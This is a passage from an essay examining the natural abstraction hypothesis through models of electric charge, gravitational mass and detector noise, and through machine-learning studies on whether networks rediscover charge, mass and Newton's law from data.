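Two detectors eventually lose the information about the charge, but observers can add more detectors. Wentworth found a related loophole in the Telephone Theorem. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throws the third away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error, so individual strings drift away from the original length. The average length in each generation stays within the error of a single cut of the original, because later generations contain more strings and their errors average out.

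An array of detectors around a source can do the same. In an extended model, detectors cover the whole sphere at a fixed density of one per unit area, so their number grows as $r^2$. Averaging their potential readings gives $Q/r$ with an error proportional to $\sigma/r$. Multiplying by $r$ gives the charge with an error that does not depend on distance, about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for $\sigma = 10^{-4}$. The error in a moment of degree $l$ grows as $r^l$, so noise eventually hides every moment except the monopole.

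An instrument that responds to force measures the field, which falls off faster than the potential by a factor of $r$, so even the error in the total charge grows in proportion to $r$. The table gives the distance at which the error in a moment reaches 1, the assumed typical size of each moment. The second column is for detectors that measure the potential and the third for those that measure the outward field, again with noise of $10^{-4}$.

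| Degree | Limit for the potential | Limit for the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 35,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 130 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 15 |

For observers who measure the potential, the total charge is the only summary that remains measurable at large distances. This is the clearest support the model offers for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Measuring the charge this way takes about five billion detectors at a distance of 20,000. Observers who measure the field would also need to increase the density of detectors as $r^2$ to keep measuring the charge. Gauss's law still holds at every distance, but at a fixed density, the flux per detector falls too quickly for the additional detectors on a larger sphere to compensate for the noise.

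The gaps between the limits also bear on a less discussed part of the hypothesis, that natural abstractions are discrete and don't shade into one another. With the potential array, it makes sense to use four numbers at distances between 130 and 20,000 and one number beyond that. The contributions of the charge and the dipole fall off with different powers of distance, so an arbitrary mixture of the two would be a poor thing to track.

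### What removes the rest of the detail?

These cases support a general claim about minds only if something in the world removes the detail for every observer. In the model, the detectors' own noise removed it. Wentworth has appealed to noise between the source and the observer, to chaos, and to a property of functions called insensitivity.

Noise between the source and the observer can single out the total charge if the space around the source is filled with neutral molecules pointing in random directions. Each layer of the chain then consists of the moments of everything inside a given sphere, which can be worked out from the potential and field on the sphere. As the sphere grows, the total dipole moment of the molecules inside it grows as $r^{3/2}$, and the source's own dipole soon becomes undetectable. The same happens to its higher moments. The flux stays exactly proportional to $Q$,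 provided that no sphere cuts through a molecule, because neutral molecules contribute nothing to it. Here the Telephone Theorem does give a summary of one number, because of the surroundings rather than the observer. The result depends on the molecules being neutral, since independent ions scattered through the same space would make the source's charge undetectable too.

Wentworth's main example of chaos in *The Plan* is a gas, which behaves like the balls in a box described earlier. A superintelligence or an alien would soon be no better than a human scientist at predicting the gas's motion, because none of them can measure the starting conditions perfectly and each collision multiplies the error. Wentworth calls this approach "territory-first" because the explanation is mostly about the gas rather than the mind observing it.

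The argument also applies to some sources. If the charges in a hot body keep rearranging without leaving it, today's dipole does not help predict next year's, but the total charge stays the same. The total charge is then a natural latent between the two dates, even without noisy detectors. *Natural Latents* describes this general pattern, in which one component of a system's state is conserved and the rest is thoroughly mixed. But many bodies do not mix. For example, the Earth's equatorial bulge has lasted for billions of years. A star is fluid and chaotic inside, but its flattening depends on its rotation, and angular momentum is also conserved, so mixing still leaves an observer with information beyond the star's mass and position.

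Static fields also lack a feature that makes the gas a convincing example. Critics who share the hope behind natural abstractions have pointed out that a gas has a wide plateau, between predictions based only on conserved quantities such as the total energy and a perfect simulation, where better measurements improve predictions very little. Errors grow exponentially, so instruments a hundred times more precise extend a detailed forecast by only a short, fixed time. The field around a charge has no such plateau. With two detectors, each hundredfold reduction in noise makes the dipole matter ten times farther away.

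Wentworth's argument from insensitivity is more general. Suppose a function has a million binary inputs, its outputs were chosen by coin flips, and an observer knows all but 50 of the inputs. The 50 unknown bits leave about $10^{15}$ possible combinations, roughly half of which lead to each output, so the observer has learned less than $10^{-15}$ bits about the output. Nearly all functions behave like this. Wentworth suggests that useful concepts correspond to the rare exceptions, and mentions that weighted votes are among the least sensitive functions, but says that a fuller description of such functions is still needed.

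A potential is a weighted sum of the charges, with each charge divided by its distance from the observer. If a million charges are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, their total is typically about 1,000 away from zero, and an observer who knows all but 50 of the signs can estimate it to within about 7. This explains very well why partial knowledge of a source is useful. It does less to explain why the total charge should be special, because the dipole and every other moment are also weighted sums of the charges.

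### Are distant bodies independent once their summaries are known?

In his star example, Wentworth also assumes that the plasma inside one star is approximately independent of the plasma inside another, given each star's mass, momentum and position. The exterior field supports part of this assumption, because one star's interior has an extremely small effect on the other's motion. But two observables can be correlated without acting on each other. Stars that formed from the same gas cloud have similar ages and compositions, so someone who analysed one would learn something about the inside of its neighbour that their masses don't reveal.

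A reader asked Wentworth whether a calculation of the Sun's path would be spoiled if two distant stars happened to be identical. He replied that a coincidence does no harm, just as two dice may show the same number, but that a systematic correlation would be a failure of the abstraction. Whether such a correlation matters depends on the question. Mass and position remain an excellent summary for predicting how stars move, even if the stars formed from the same cloud. If the question is what the stars are made of, the latent has to include the cloud's composition, so it is no longer the summary that the gravitational field provides.

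### Who decides what the observables are?

The definition of a natural latent applies only after the world has been divided into observables. The critical review mentioned earlier objects that different divisions give different answers. Its example is two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation, which physicists use just as often, may share none.

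The detector model has the same weakness. If we replace the two readings with their average and their difference, the new quantities are uncorrelated because the two detectors are equally variable, and they are independent if the readings are normally distributed. The charge then appears only in the average, so no information about it is redundant and there is no longer a natural latent, even though the data are the same. Describing the potential on a sphere by its angular patterns has a similar effect, because the charge then appears in only one of them.

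Wentworth answers that physics supplies a preferred division, since causes act locally and an average of distant readings does not exist in any one place. This seems right for the detectors, because it would be odd to treat the average of readings from two instruments a light-year apart as a more basic observable than either reading. The review expresses doubt that locality settles every case, because many local changes made together can amount to a non-local one.

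*What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* also objects to theorems about infinite limits, using a gear as an example. Given the gear's overall rotation, the jiggling of far-apart pieces of its metal is independent. The rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is one more detail lost in noise. In the two-detector model, likewise, nothing survives as $r$ tends to infinity, and the total charge is a good summary only at intermediate distances. Wentworth accepted that abstractions have to work at finite distances, and the error terms in *Natural Latents* are a direct response to that need.

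### Instruments and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds that share concepts do so almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and one with unlimited memory may have no use for categories. To isolate the effect of goals, the post describes a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A program rewarded for making the top half black and the bottom half white benefits from the concept of a half. An otherwise identical program, rewarded for a white rim around a black centre, benefits from the concept of a rim instead. The post challenges anyone to name an abstraction that no mind could be designed to lack.

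In the comments, Wentworth replied that observers do not need similar senses, though the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but found both concepts useful once they could detect them. He accepted that goals are a fair test, and that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find general-purpose systems with different goals or constraints that failed to converge. Narrow or weak systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. A capable system could avoid them by simulating everything in detail, but that would take an enormous amount of computation, so reasoning that is correct and needs little computation should use them.

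For charges, the effect of greater capability is less simple, because observers with better instruments have reason to keep more moments. With both prior spreads equal to 1, an observer whose noise is $10^{-4}$ finds the charge alone sufficient and readable at distances between 100 and 10,000. For an observer whose noise is $10^{-7}$, the range is 3,200 to 10 million, so the two agree only between 3,200 and 10,000. If the better instrument's noise is below $10^{-8}$, there is no distance at which the charge alone is sufficient and readable for both. Even observers with the same hardware can differ in this way, because one can reduce noise by averaging many readings.

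Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observables, so it does not strictly cover this disagreement. That hardly matters here, because the shorter list of moments is the beginning of the longer one. If Bob has the longer list, he can always translate Alice's summary, although she cannot translate all of his. This result is weaker than the hypothesis as people usually state it, but it would still help anyone trying to understand an unfamiliar mind.

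An observer's goals affect the list more than its instruments do. Predicting how a charged molecule will drift in a uniform field requires its charge, while predicting which way it will turn requires its dipole, not its charge. An astronomer with a large enough telescope may care more about the pattern of spots on a star's surface than about the star's mass or position. Wentworth could reply that a general-purpose agent will eventually face all of these questions and want all of the answers. The moments are at least a shared set of quantities that such agents could use.

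Two minds may have the same information and still find it hard to exchange. The critical review gives the extreme case of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled message and the original contain the same information. The downward continuation of satellite gravity data is a milder case, since the measurements determine the field at the ground in principle but small errors can ruin the calculation. *The Plan* lists the choice of representation among the problems that natural latents leave open, along with which laws connect the summaries once an observer has them.

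## Do learning systems find charge and mass without being told of them?

If charge and mass are natural abstractions, a machine-learning system that learns to predict how matter behaves should come to use them even if its training data doesn't label them. Researchers have tested this with atoms and planets. The meaning of the results depends on how much physics the designers built in, because one adjustable number per body and a $1/r$ interaction already make up most of the concept of charge.

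### Charges from energies and forces

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, which is much faster than a full quantum-mechanical calculation. Most of these networks consider only each atom's close neighbours, so they miss electric forces between distant atoms. Cheng (2024), in *Latent Ewald summation for machine learning of long-range interactions*, added these forces with a second network, which assigns each atom a hidden number $q_i$ based on its surroundings. A fixed formula then converts the hidden numbers into energy. For an isolated molecule it is

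$$E_{\text{long}} = \frac{k}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} q_iq_j\,\frac{\mathrm{erf}\!\left(r_{ij}/\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\right)}{r_{ij}},$$

plus a term for each atom separately. The length $\sigma$ is usually 0.1 nanometres. Beyond about 0.3 nanometres the function erf is almost exactly 1, and the formula is Coulomb's law. (Chemists simulate liquids as endlessly repeating cells, and Ewald summation is a standard way to add up the terms for all the copies.) Training adjusts both networks until the energies and forces come out right. It uses no information about charges, and the hidden numbers do not have to add up to the correct total.

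Cheng's tests used four hidden numbers per atom. King, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning of charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces*, used only one, so that they could compare it with physical charge. In a simulated gas of 64 positive and 64 negative charges, ten training arrangements were enough to recover the charges almost exactly. They then simulated potassium fluoride in water, with charges of −0.8476 on each oxygen atom, +0.4238 on each hydrogen and ±1 on the ions. The method recovered all of them after a couple of hundred examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces* (Kim, King and colleagues, 2024), gives the full data set as 1,206 arrangements of bulk liquid and 603 with a surface. The formula contains only products of two charges, so the method can't determine the overall sign,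 and the researchers chose it afterwards.

Both simulations used Coulomb's law with fixed charges, and the method has the same law built in. The tests therefore show that training can find the charges when the law is given, but not that it would arrive at the idea of charge.

Real molecules are a harder case because their electrons are spread out and can be divided among the atoms in many ways. *Simultaneous learning of static and dynamic charges* notes that none of these ways is clearly the best. King and colleagues trained their method on quantum-mechanical energies and forces for polar dipeptides (pairs of linked amino acids). The hidden charges agreed only roughly with one standard set of atomic charges ($R^2$ = 0.87, where 1 means a perfect linear relation), but the standard sets disagree with each other about as much. The dipole moments calculated from the hidden charges matched the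 quantum-mechanical ones with an $R^2$ of 0.991, and the quadrupole moments with 0.911, although the training data contained neither.

This fits the theory of exterior fields, since many different assignments of charge to the atoms give the same moments. It is also the best evidence from this method for natural abstractions, because the quantum-mechanical data did not come from a formula with one charge per atom.

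### When the total charge goes missing

King and colleagues found that the hidden charges usually added up to about the right total. *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials* (Ibrahim, 2026) tested a case in which they did not. It used two kinds of cluster, both with a total charge of +1. The first had nine sodium atoms and eight chlorine atoms, and the second had one fewer sodium atom. In a model trained on the energies and forces of 2,000 such clusters, the hidden charges added up to about +0.2 for the first kind and −0.8 for the second.

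The totals differ by a whole unit because each hidden charge depends only on nearby atoms. Removing a sodium atom removes its hidden charge, and the hidden charges on the far side of the cluster cannot change to compensate. The model still predicted energies well, with an average error of 0.58 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Forcing the hidden charges to add up to the correct total reduced the error to 0.42, while a model without hidden charges had an error of 1.44.

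An outside observer could use Gauss's law to measure a cluster's total charge, but every cluster in the training data was isolated, with nothing outside it for that charge to act on. King and colleagues had also trained a model on pairs of oppositely charged molecules, between about 0.5 and 1.2 nanometres apart. Trained on only ten arrangements, it assigned the molecules charges of +0.83 and −1.08, where the true values were +1 and −1. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that a learner finds the total charge when its training task depends on it.

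Ibrahim also compared models trained with and without the constraint on the total charge. In liquid water, their hidden charges were almost perfectly correlated and differed only by a factor of about 1.2. In a second set of water data, the two models' charges had opposite signs. In the charged clusters, the correlation was only 0.61, even after adjusting for the different totals. The agreement in water is weak evidence that different minds would converge, because the two models had nearly the same design. The disagreement in the clusters is more informative, since it shows that even very similar learners can divide up the charge differently when the data do not determine the division.

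The hidden charges are also not conserved locally. In a simulation of water with the constrained model, the hidden charge of a molecule fluctuated by about 0.04 electron charges, with the opposite charge spread over the rest of the liquid. Ibrahim proves that hidden charges of this kind can screen like a conductor even when there are no ions. The trained model seems to have avoided this, since a fit to the simulation gave a finite dielectric constant, between 19 and 71. But the fit extrapolates to distances larger than the training cells, so the training did not guarantee this result. Ibrahim concludes that designers would have to build local conservation into the model to be sure of it.

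### Masses from the motions of the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried to recover both masses and the law of gravity. They used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. A graph network, which represents bodies as points and their interactions as links, calculated a force $\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ for each of the 465 pairs from the displacement between them and one adjustable number $v_i$ for each body. The acceleration was then

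$$\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_j \mathbf{f}_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf{f}_{ij} = -\mathbf{f}_{ji}.$$

The researchers set the Sun's number to 1 and fitted the others during training. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits data, to describe the forces the network had learned. The best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. When they re-estimated the masses with it, the results matched the true relative masses almost perfectly.

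The network had to learn the inverse-square law and the values of the masses, but not the concept of mass. The two equations above are Newton's second and third laws, which imply that when two bodies interact only with each other, the ratio of their accelerations is the inverse of the ratio of their numbers. This is one way to define mass, so any version of the network that fitted the data well would contain something like it. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that no one can discover a theory without some assumptions. The data were also unusually clean, because NASA calculates these positions from a model of the solar system already fitted to observations.

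*Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021) describes another method trained on calculated positions of this kind. The method reproduced the slow turning of Mercury's orbit better than Newton's law does, and researchers can work out each body's mass from the motions it learned.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no built-in force law or number for each body. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and trained the network to predict the next position as if it were the next word in a sentence. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

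To test whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression on its predictions recovered the correct law all five times.

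That comparison was partly unfair, because the transformer could not have learned the planets' masses from the orbits, whereas the simple method received them directly. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The only other trace of the mass would be the star's slight movement in response to the planet, which for a typical planet in these data is nearly 200 times smaller than one of the 7,000 intervals.

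Vafa and colleagues also ran a version without this problem, training a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies moved around their common centre, so their motion revealed the mass ratio. The formula they recovered was still wrong, with force proportional to $m_1e^{-r}$, so the network's failure to use Newton's force law seems real.

They suggest that such networks keep what their training task rewards. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This resembles the missing total charge in the isolated clusters.

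Three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a smaller version of the force test, in which nobody told them the numbers were forces. Much stronger models are now available, but even their success would not show independent discovery, because language models learn about Newton from their training text.

### The effect of a shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the division of coordinates into intervals. The network initially treats the intervals as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn which positions are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its internal representation had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead trained smaller transformers on continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions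 so that the networks learned to correct small errors.

These changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. The outcome then depended on how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how accurately a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from inside the network.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
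|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long memory, the network appeared to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler would have done. When it could use only two positions, it appeared to calculate the force. Its long-range predictions were better with the long memory.

It is easy to see why the restriction works. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

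$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{r}_{n-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_n}{r_n^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate the last term to predict well. Liu and colleagues describe this as a minimal assumption, since it doesn't refer to gravity or mass, but it leaves the network few other ways to predict well.

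The experiment also cannot show whether a network finds mass. Liu and colleagues set $GM$ to 1 in every solar system, so the force depended only on the current position, which the network received as an input. If $GM$ had varied, two positions would not have been enough to find it, because an observer needs at least three to measure how much a path bends.

Finding the ellipse instead of the force may support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Either half of a long enough record of an orbit determines the ellipse and the planet's timing along it, and once these are known, one half provides no further information about the other. The ellipse and timing therefore form a natural latent between the two halves, while the force does not, because it changes along the orbit. Natural latents summarise particular systems, and a network could use all of them without using Newton's formula.

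### What would be a fair test?

Vafa and colleagues' solar systems contain a good candidate for a natural latent, the mass of the star. It affects every planet's orbit, and the size and period of any one orbit are enough to calculate it. Their tests either combined the masses with positions and velocities or concerned the force, so they do not show whether the transformer had a separate internal variable for the star's mass.

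Researchers could check this without looking inside the network by keeping one planet's record and replacing its companions' records with those of planets orbiting a heavier star. If the network uses a shared mass, its early predictions should show the first planet's path bending more sharply towards its star. Later, the planet's own record would contain enough information to make the companions' records unnecessary.

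A similar test for charge could train networks on readings from detectors around random clusters of charges, without building in a hidden number for each charge or a $1/r$ formula. The total charge would have to vary between clusters and affect the readings. Networks trained only on noisy, distant readings should learn to depend on the total charge, and those trained closer in should also use the dipole and higher moments. To test for convergence, the networks should differ in design, instruments and goals. Researchers should count two internal variables as the same if each can be calculated from the other, since a network could fit the data equally well using the charge or twice the charge.

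The experiment would also need a control in which total charge alone doesn't determine the distant field. A short-ranged field would provide one, because a shell and a solid ball with the same total charge would then act from outside like point charges of different strengths. A network trained on distant readings from such bodies should use the strength of the equivalent point charge. If researchers found the total charge in the network just as easily, their method would probably be detecting what they expected to find instead of what the network used.
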